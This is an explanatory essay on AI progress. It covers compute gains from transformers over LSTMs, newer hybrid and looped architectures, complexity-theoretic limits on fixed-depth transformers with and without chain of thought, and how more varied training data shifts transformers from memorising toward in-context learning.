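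They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a curve of the form A·C^−α to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformers, 0.089 for the retro ones and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the later refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM curve is flatter, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, the gain calculated from the fitted curves is about 77-fold.

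The exponents explain why the gain grows. With a curve of this form, lowering the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the compute by (3.4/2.5)^(1/α):

- for the LSTM, 1.36^(1/0.067) ≈ 98
- for the transformer, 1.36^(1/0.093) ≈ 27

Both networks improve by the same amount, but the LSTM's compute rises by a factor of 98 and the transformer's by a factor of 27, so the gain grows by a factor of 98/27 ≈ 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29. In general, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay constant.

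Part of the 29-fold saving in compute comes from using less data. Text and model size grew together in these runs, so the saving corresponds very roughly to 5.4 times less text and 5.4 times fewer parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and training text as the Chinchilla results recommend, which doesn't change the architecture, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. On that scale, replacing the LSTM makes up 72% of the total gain, and the LSTM and Chinchilla changes together make up 88%.

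If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from one 2017 invention, the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured progress, and adds that better data may too.

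Patel and Han (2026) provide some direct evidence for the role of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, the newer text gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer designs 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison does not measure the effect of replacing the LSTM. It also concerns better-chosen text more than larger amounts of it. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that much design work went into making large runs possible.

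### Where the estimate is weak

The total of 3,360 depends on extending the curves to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest experiment. To test its sensitivity, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller. Even with the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The gap within the experiments is more reliable, though it also depends on the method. Using individual training runs instead of the fitted curves reduces it from 7.9 to 5.9.

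The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search might find better settings. They also trained the LSTM by sending the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn links between distant words. Their use of a single layer is less of a concern, because two layers gave worse results at every size.

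The team also used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably put the transformer at a disadvantage, because its strength is using information from far back in a text. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers improved faster with size than LSTMs because they made better use of long passages. The difference in slope is therefore unlikely to come only from how this team trained its LSTMs, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

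Sanderson and colleagues reached a broadly similar estimate in a different way. They took the compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, in which it matched or beat the best translation systems of the day. The transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 operations against a rival's 7.7 × 10^19 in one comparison, and 2.3 × 10^19 against 1.2 × 10^21 in another, which suggests a 20- to 50-fold gain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival in the second comparison was a group of convolutional networks, not LSTMs, and training several networks to work together takes a lot of compute.

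Sanderson and colleagues did not train any LSTMs themselves, but they tested smaller refinements in transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters. They found that gains measured at one size may not hold at another. Three refinements that together gained 3.5 in the smaller model gained only 1.8 in the larger. Two less resource-intensive forms of attention made the smaller model clearly less efficient but barely affected the larger one.

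### Newer architectures at matched compute

Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022, that found little change in scaling exponents from one architecture to another, but the transformer may be an exception. Whether the exponent changes matters for premise 3. If a better architecture has the same exponent, a developer could match it by training the old one with a fixed multiple of the resources. If it has a better exponent, that multiple grows with scale.

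In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three of every four attention layers with a modern recurrent layer that, unlike the LSTM, allows parallel training. They trained these hybrids and ordinary transformers on the same text, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to both. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but B, the constant in the data term, was 83.7 for the hybrids and 94.9 for the transformers. Because the exponent on data is so small, even this 12% difference means that hybrids need substantially less text to match transformers. Merrill and colleagues project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times less text at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times less at 70 billion, although 70 billion is far outside the range of sizes they fitted.

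They also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to compare with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size, trained in almost the same way. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer. This is among the most direct evidence for premise 3, that a new architecture can learn more from the same text. However, at the end of the main training stage, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics but behind in programming, where it took the lead only after further training on selected material.

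In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can also be trained in parallel, in 672 runs of up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute they tested. (Several of the team work at NXAI, the company that hosts the study's code, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM.) Recurrence itself was evidently not what held the LSTM back. But the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from its recurrent operation needing less compute than attention, which allows a larger network for the same total compute. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models at each level of compute, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size had nearly the same loss.

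*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that scaling exponents can still improve. Their best design starts training with fewer layers and duplicates the middle block partway through. Its gain over an ordinary transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 operations to 1.55 at 10^20. With a simpler change, which rescales the signal between blocks and adds back the output of an early block, the gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25 without added parameters. A 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, did slightly better than the curve predicted.

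Chen and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies may have missed such effects. When they trained the simpler design with settings tuned for an ordinary transformer, its better exponent disappeared. The same problem could affect the LSTM result in the opposite direction, since badly chosen settings can make a good architecture's results look flat.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, the improvement is small compared with the transformer's in 2017. The gain from their best design grew by a factor of 1.2 as compute increased a hundredfold. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 3.6 over the same range, according to Gundlach and colleagues' exponents.

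### Knowledge and reasoning in looped models

Looped transformers are more relevant to the difference between knowledge and intelligence. They pass the text through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation steps without adding parameters. Some researchers hope this will improve reasoning in particular.

The benefit of looping depends on what the comparison holds equal. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models that had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 3 points higher on a standard set of tests, but every extra pass through the block used more compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) held compute equal and found that the looped models did worse. A looped model with 410 million parameters that ran its block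 four times matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

Looping did better when text was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, enough repetition that large models soon begin to memorise the text. Running a block more often gave the network more computation without adding parameters that it could use to memorise. The looped models matched the best loss of carefully tuned ordinary models with 2.2 times less compute, so the best architecture can depend on how much data there is.

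If architecture determined reasoning ability and data supplied knowledge, looped models might reason better than their loss suggests. An earlier study by Saunshi and colleagues gave some support to this idea. At equal compute, looped models did worse on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning tests. Schwethelm and colleagues looked for the same pattern and found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks. Their models were small, and they suggest that a difference might have appeared if the training text had contained more reasoning.

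The LSTM experiments count against the strict reading of premise 3, in which an architecture fixes a model's level of ability. When Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTMs more text and parameters, the models' loss kept falling, though more slowly than the transformers' loss. Architecture determined how much the networks gained from additional data and compute. This effect was substantial, but it was measured on the prediction of web pages, which is different from general intelligence in the sceptics' sense. None of these studies measured how quickly two architectures with equal loss learn an unfamiliar task.

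## Problems a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve in one pass

Some problems are almost certainly impossible for a transformer to solve in a single pass through its layers, whatever its parameters and therefore whatever its training data. This result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It is stricter than the results of training experiments, which can only show that one architecture improves faster than another.

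Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A model is given a list of n swaps and must output each cup's final position. If the list is "swap positions 1 and 3, swap positions 3 and 5, swap positions 4 and 2", the row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA and finally to CDEBA. Cup A finishes in position 5. The order of the swaps matters, because A would finish in position 3 if the first two swaps changed places.

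The obvious way to track a row of items through n swaps is to update the row after each one, which takes n sequential steps. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel within each layer, so a 48-layer network performs 48 rounds of computation whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. To track a long list in one pass, it would need a method that takes fewer sequential steps.

Some tracking problems have one. If someone flips a light switch n times, a model can ignore the order, count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even. There is also a shortcut for four cups, though a more complicated one. Nobody knows of one for five. (The mathematical property responsible is also the reason why equations of the fifth degree have no general solution using only arithmetic and roots.)

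### TC⁰ and NC¹

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that have to happen in sequence.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only as a polynomial such as n² or n³. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that enough processors working side by side could solve in a fixed number of steps. They include counting the flips of the switch, adding up a column of numbers and sorting a list.

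In NC¹, the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, but each gate reads at most two inputs. The cup problem belongs to this class because swaps can be combined in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 combine into one rearrangement of the row, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on. The next round combines those rearrangements in pairs. Each round halves the number left, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

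Tracking five cups is also "complete" for NC¹, meaning that a very simple procedure can turn any other problem in the class into a cup-tracking problem. So if constant-depth circuits could track the cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that this problem, though it looks artificial, also arises in stories about people trading coins and in Python programs that swap items in a list. They also proved that following a chess game is NC¹-complete if the text gives only the starting and finishing square of each move. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

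### What the theorem rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits it uses to store each number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Twenty bits can distinguish a million positions, so a token can still point to any other token, but the network cannot pack the whole input into one number.

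*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual argument, which replaces the network with a circuit piece by piece. Every operation in a layer has an equivalent circuit of constant depth. Attention is the part that needs threshold gates, because it averages up to n numbers. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

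This argument applies whatever the values of the parameters, so a network trained on more text, on better text or by a different method would still be limited to TC⁰. Extra layers would not remove the limit unless their number grew with the length of the list. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, every fixed-depth transformer must therefore get some sufficiently long lists of swaps wrong, whatever data it was trained on.

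The assumption about precision is reasonable. Transformers with unlimited precision could simulate any computer, but no real machine has it. With a constant number of bits, transformers are weaker still and cannot determine which of two candidates has more votes in an arbitrarily long list. David Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) that the limit also holds at levels of precision far beyond what is practical.

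More importantly, the theorem applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A given transformer might handle ten swaps, or a thousand, without error. Real models also have a maximum input length. For the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example, 18 rounds of combining pairs would be enough. If each round took only two or three layers, a network with several dozen layers could in principle track every list that fit within that limit.

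### Whether the two classes differ

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is proved, but the conclusion about the cups also requires TC⁰ and NC¹ to be different, which is widely believed but had not been proved by late November 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta described even the weaker claim that TC⁰ is smaller than P as open. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. ECCC (2026), an online archive of complexity theory research, lists no proof of the conjecture among its reports from early October to 21 November.

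A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would have to show that some problem in NC¹ needs more than polynomially many gates at every constant depth. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong bounds of this kind even for threshold circuits of depth three. But the gap may be smaller than that suggests. The open-problem entry *TC0 wires* states that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^−d) connections to solve the light-switch problem, where c is about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC¹-complete problem, for every c above 1, would separate the two classes.

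AI may also have produced a new result in this field. In an OpenAI preprint from November, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument that circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates to check a list for duplicates, where a is a positive constant. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, independent specialists still have to verify the argument. Earlier bounds for comparable problems on general circuits grew only in proportion to n. Even if the new bound is correct, it is far too small to separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

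Some limits on transformers depend only on the weaker assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Under that assumption, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve Horn-clause satisfiability in one pass. This problem involves following chains of if-then rules to see whether they lead to a contradiction. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, the argument about the cups would fail, but this limit could still hold.

### How a recurrent network tracks the cups

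Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a recurrent network can store the current one and update it as it reads each swap. One layer and one pass are therefore enough for a list of any length. The LSTM, an older architecture that needed far more compute than the transformer to predict web pages, is a recurrent network and so has the advantage on this problem.

Recurrent networks have this advantage because they work through the list in order, which also makes them slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff. They speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

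Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found support for this idea in state-space models, a newer family that includes S4 and Mamba. Like recurrent networks, these models carry a memory from token to token, but their designers restricted how the memory can change so that training could run in parallel. The researchers proved that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC⁰, so they cannot track the cups if the conjecture is true.

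A small change removes the restriction. These models update their memory by multiplying it by a grid of numbers. If the current token can determine the whole grid, one layer is enough to track the cups. The computation can still run in parallel instead of one token at a time, but the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Merrill and colleagues left open whether the modified design would work well in a large language model.

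### Writing down the intermediate steps

The theorem applies to one pass and excludes a model that reads its own output. Language models read their own output whenever they write more than one token. A model can therefore write "CBADE" after the first swap, "CBEDA" after the second, and so on. Producing each row is a small task of fixed size, because it requires only the previous row and the next swap. Each token also requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of swaps.

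How much this chain of thought adds depends on its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, several of which assume a simplified form of attention:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that takes linear time, and none that needs more than about quadratic time |
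| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

A few words of reasoning about a million swaps would not help, then, but writing the row after every swap would.

The result for P comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records what the machine did. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position. Then it uses attention, which is well suited to this kind of lookup, to find the last time the machine was there and copy the symbol that the machine wrote.

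*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, which needs at most as many written steps as there are gates in a circuit that solves the problem. Both results show only what is possible, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer would probably be impractical. Tracking the cups takes relatively little computation, since the written work grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

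### More layers, or the same layers again

A developer can instead let the number of layers grow with the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track the cups if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number of layers. The same growth is enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a network, a problem that underlies many kinds of multi-step reasoning.

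A looped transformer can get this extra depth by repeating its layers more often on longer inputs. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) showed that such a model can, in theory, reproduce chain of thought internally. Ordinary chain of thought is also a kind of loop, because the same layers run again to add each new token. A looped model can instead update its representation of every token at once each time its layers repeat.

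Looping saves many repetitions in tracking the cups. Each loop can combine pairs of swaps all along the list, so the number of loops needs to grow only with log n. A transformer that wrote that many tokens instead of looping would remain in TC⁰. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows more generally that a looped model can do anything deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of repetitions, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic.

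A sceptic could count looping as a new architecture because it changes the design of the network. Chain of thought leaves the network unchanged, so a developer can use it to get around the single-pass limit while keeping the ordinary transformer. In terms of premise 3, the architecture limits what the model can compute in one pass, but not what it can work out by writing intermediate steps.

### What training finds

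The limits apply to every possible setting of the parameters, so no training method can overcome them. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this by training small networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible states:

- rearranging five cups, using only the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce
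- rearranging four cups, again with an even number of swaps, while also keeping a count that returns to 0 after 4
- adding numbers on a clock with 60 positions

The networks had to give the correct state after every item in the sequence, which gave them more guidance in training than a single final answer would have. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy on new sequences. A single-layer recurrent network and the modified state-space model learned all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences of cup rearrangements became longer.

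The theory predicts the result for five cups. The result for four cups is more surprising, because constant-depth circuits can solve that task. Perhaps transformers cannot represent the solution, since they may not be able to solve every problem in TC⁰, or perhaps they can represent it but training does not find it. More examples might help only in the second case. The main experiment does not show whether they would, because it varied the number of layers and the sequence length but not the number of training examples. For five cups, extra examples might improve accuracy at a given length, but if the conjecture holds, they could not produce a fixed network that works at every length.

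*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports that the depth needed in theory for this kind of tracking closely matches the depth at which training succeeds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) looks inside trained transformers and finds that they learn something similar to the method of combining pairs. Some also learn to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements before the harder step of identifying the correct one.

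Li and colleagues tested how well transformers track five objects through a list of rearrangements, with and without written steps. Without the steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of the five positions at random. Accuracy rose sharply when the models wrote out the intermediate arrangements, especially in networks with few layers. Writing the steps gave the models the extra sequential computation that, in theory, they need for this task.

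A model that writes its steps can still make mistakes. If it handled each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would complete a thousand swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. More training data could plausibly produce this kind of improvement, because a transformer can easily compute a single swap in one pass.

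## When more varied data turns memorising into learning

Within the limits of a single pass, a transformer can run many different procedures, and which one it learns depends on training. When researchers make the training problems varied enough, some small transformers stop relying on stored solutions and start working out new ones from the examples in the prompt. This conflicts with premise 1, which assumes that more data adds only knowledge and practised skills. If that were true, a network trained on more problems would store more answers but keep finding them in the same way.

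### Two procedures for the same problem

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on problems with a hidden rule. Each rule was a list of eight weights, and the output was the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Each prompt contained 16 examples of one rule, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it.

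The researchers drew a pool of rules before training, and every training prompt used a rule from that pool with fresh inputs and noise. In the main experiment, they varied only the size of the pool and kept the network, the training method and the number of prompts the same.

A network can do well on such prompts by memorising the pool. It then compares each stored rule wᵢ with the examples so far and averages the rules, giving more weight to those that fit:

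ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ·wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

The weights pᵢ add up to 1. No procedure does better on rules from the pool, but this one can only return a weighted average of the rules it has stored.

The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no stored rules:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of the table X holds one example's inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, so that noise in a few examples cannot change it much.

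Suppose the input is a single number and the pool contains two rules, y = 0.5x and y = −x. The prompt gives noise-free examples at x = 1 and x = 2 and asks for the output at x = 3. If the true rule is y = 2x, the example outputs are 2 and 4. The squared errors add up to 11.25 for the first stored rule and 45 for the second, so the weighted average relies almost entirely on y = 0.5x. Ridge regression estimates a slope of (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.90.

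| True rule | Correct answer at x = 3 | Weighted average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.5x (in the pool) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| y = 2x (new) | 6 | 1.50 | 5.71 |

Memorising is slightly better on the familiar rule and hopeless on the new one.

### What a larger pool changes

Each network saw 128 million prompts. Networks trained on pools of up to about 64 rules, with about 2 million or more prompts per rule, behaved like the weighted average and failed on new rules. With larger pools, the networks' predictions moved towards ridge regression. The network trained on 32,768 rules did about as well as ridge regression on rules it had never seen, although it had only about 3,900 prompts per rule.

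Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts without adding rules. When the pool was just below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the extra prompts moved the network towards the weighted average and away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, they moved it closer to ridge regression, even on new rules. The extra prompts could therefore make the network better or worse at learning, depending on how varied the data was.

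Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its own training problems than memorising would have allowed. This might mean it had trained too briefly, so the researchers trained a smaller network, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, for four times as long. The threshold did not change. The network also had not stored a rule close to every possible one. When the number of weights in a rule doubled, the pool of training rules it needed only roughly doubled, whereas covering the space of possible rules would take a pool that grew exponentially with the number of weights.

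Other experiments with a fixed amount of data also suggest that variety matters. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divided 1.2 million prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, and the gap between performance on familiar and new tasks narrowed as the number of tasks grew. In *Only-IF* (2024), models trained on a million examples never managed to follow new instructions when the examples covered fewer than 300 distinct instructions, but succeeded when they covered more than 1,000, even with few examples of each.

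### Why the network switches

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but the network has to store every task. A general procedure takes the same space however many tasks there are. They write the log odds that the network will memorise as

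γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising. C is the extra complexity of storing the tasks. γ and α are fitted constants, and C contains a third. A larger pool favours the general procedure because it raises C, while longer training favours memorising because it increases the first term. The formula predicted the outputs of transformers very closely throughout training, in regression and two other settings.

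It also implies that a network can learn a general procedure and later lose it. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this with medium-sized pools. Even with large pools, they found that networks drifted slowly towards memorising. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim that training above the threshold only brings the network closer to ridge regression. However, the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, and the switch might never happen if the two procedures came to give nearly the same answers.

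More recent work suggests both groups may be partly right. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a limited number of random processes. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of processes. Below the lower one, the network memorised the processes. Between the two, it learned a general procedure but eventually switched to memorising. Above the upper one, it seemed to keep the general procedure indefinitely, apparently because it could not reliably store and retrieve so many processes.

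If limited storage favours the general procedure over memorising, a bigger network should need more varied data, and some evidence suggests it does. Raventós and colleagues found that making their small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, though widening the larger one had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorising in networks with wider layers. Adding parameters without adding variety could therefore make a network rely more on memorised data.

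### Repetition, rarity and the role of architecture

Language models learn from examples in their prompts, even though the web text they are trained on is not arranged as sets of examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of natural data that might explain this. They trained a network on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by one that the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching image earlier in the sequence. To see which it had learned, the researchers showed it two new characters, four times each, with arbitrary labels.

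Transformers learned the new labels only when the training data was "bursty" and included many characters that were rare overall. In bursty data, a character often appears several times in one sequence, as an unusual name does in a news story. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved learning from the prompt and weakened memory for labels. A single network had both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language.

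Variety across sequences is therefore only part of the explanation. It makes memorising harder, but repetition within a sequence also helps by making it useful to look back at earlier parts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition within the prompt made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner, but also brought a risk of overfitting.

Architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM and with a simpler recurrent network, each with the same depth and number of parameters. Neither did better than guessing on the new characters, despite an extensive search for good training settings. This is strong evidence that data alone was not enough for those networks, but it does not show that only transformers can learn this way. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested language models built on the state-space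 model Mamba. When the examples in the prompt swapped the usual labels, for instance marking hateful messages as harmless, these models also learned the swap. Models that relied on attention still improved most as the number of examples grew.

The way developers build up a network can also affect what it learns from the same data. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third was a looped model that ran eight of its layers twice. Both alternatives gained more than the ordinary model from a longer context. Given eight worked examples, the grown model scored about 7 points higher than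 the ordinary one on mathematical word problems, while the looped model's lead had almost disappeared.

The grown model's result counts against premise 3, because that model finished training with the same architecture as the ordinary one. Its advantage must have come from how it was trained. But Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so chance may account for some of the difference.

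### The constant gain from context

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) provide the best support for the sceptics in this area in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured how much a language model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. This gain rose sharply early in training, after roughly one to three billion tokens in their small models, then stayed about the same however much longer the model trained. It was also about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

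The sharp rise coincided with the appearance of "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The timing has held up in other models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found that the steepest rise in the Pythia models, a family built for research, came between one and two billion tokens of training, also as induction heads formed.

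The gain from context could easily miss improvements in learning ability, so these results don't establish that more text and more parameters stop improving that ability very early, or that larger models simply know more. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the large models' advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Some of that advantage probably comes from knowledge, but a model that learned more from ten tokens would show the same pattern. Because the score starts at token 50, this faster learning would be part of the model's starting point and not its measured gain.

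The same fall in loss also raises the typical probability of the correct token by more percentage points when the loss starts lower. Loss is logarithmic, so a fall of 0.4 multiplies that probability by about 1.5 whatever the starting loss. That takes a model with a loss of 3 from 5% to 7%, and one with a loss of 2 from 14% to 20%. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the further gain is harder for a large model because it has already used the easier clues.

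Tests with explicit tasks do show differences between large and small models. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), small models tend to keep the usual meanings of labels when the prompt reverses them, while larger ones can adopt the new meanings if they get enough examples. Experiments by Kapl and colleagues also suggest that the gain from context and learning from worked examples depend on partly different mechanisms. Disabling induction heads hurt the gain from context more, while disabling another type of attention head hurt learning from worked examples more.

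### Whether large language models do the same

The separate tasks in a collection of web text are hard to count, so the threshold for regression rules has no obvious equivalent in a large language model. Researchers can still check whether such models have learned a procedure that works on material they have never seen. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave Pythia models ten random tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and tested whether the models produced the target. These random sequences could not have been in the training text, so memorising would not help. The model with 70 million parameters succeeded 5% of the time, the one with 160 million 52%, and every model with at least 410 million about 99%.

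These scores overstate how general the procedure was. Accuracy fell when the sequence consisted of rarer tokens, even in the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. This contradicts Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads as following a rule that applies whatever the tokens are. The same model also struggled to learn from examples which word to copy from a list of four. It was right 90% of the time when the task was to copy the last word and 78% for the first, but only 22% for the second. Today's models are far more capable than Pythia, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that Pythia combined general ability with dependence on familiar material.

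The data-based explanation also seems to apply to ordinary language. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used training data built from the statistics of natural word pairs. Whether strong induction heads formed depended on how often a word recurred within a passage and how reliably the same word followed it. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found that Wikipedia and two large web collections contain many exact repetitions, some of them 20 tokens long. Ordinary text therefore has the kind of repetition that mattered in these experiments, but nobody has shown in a full-scale language model that variety triggers a switch like the one in regression.

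### A general ability or another narrow skill

A sceptic can object that ridge regression is just a skill, and that the network has memorised this one method instead of thousands of rules. Ridge regression solves new problems only if they are linear, like every training problem.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version of this objection by training transformers on only part of the space of linear rules. Each rule was a direction in ten dimensions, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of a central direction. With a narrow angle, the networks did well on new rules from the same region and badly elsewhere. Once the angle reached about 120°, they did equally well in every direction, including almost opposite the centre. In ten dimensions, a region of that size covers about 94% of all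 directions, so the networks had less left to generalise to than the angle suggests. Some of the rules they solved were still more than 50° from anything in training.

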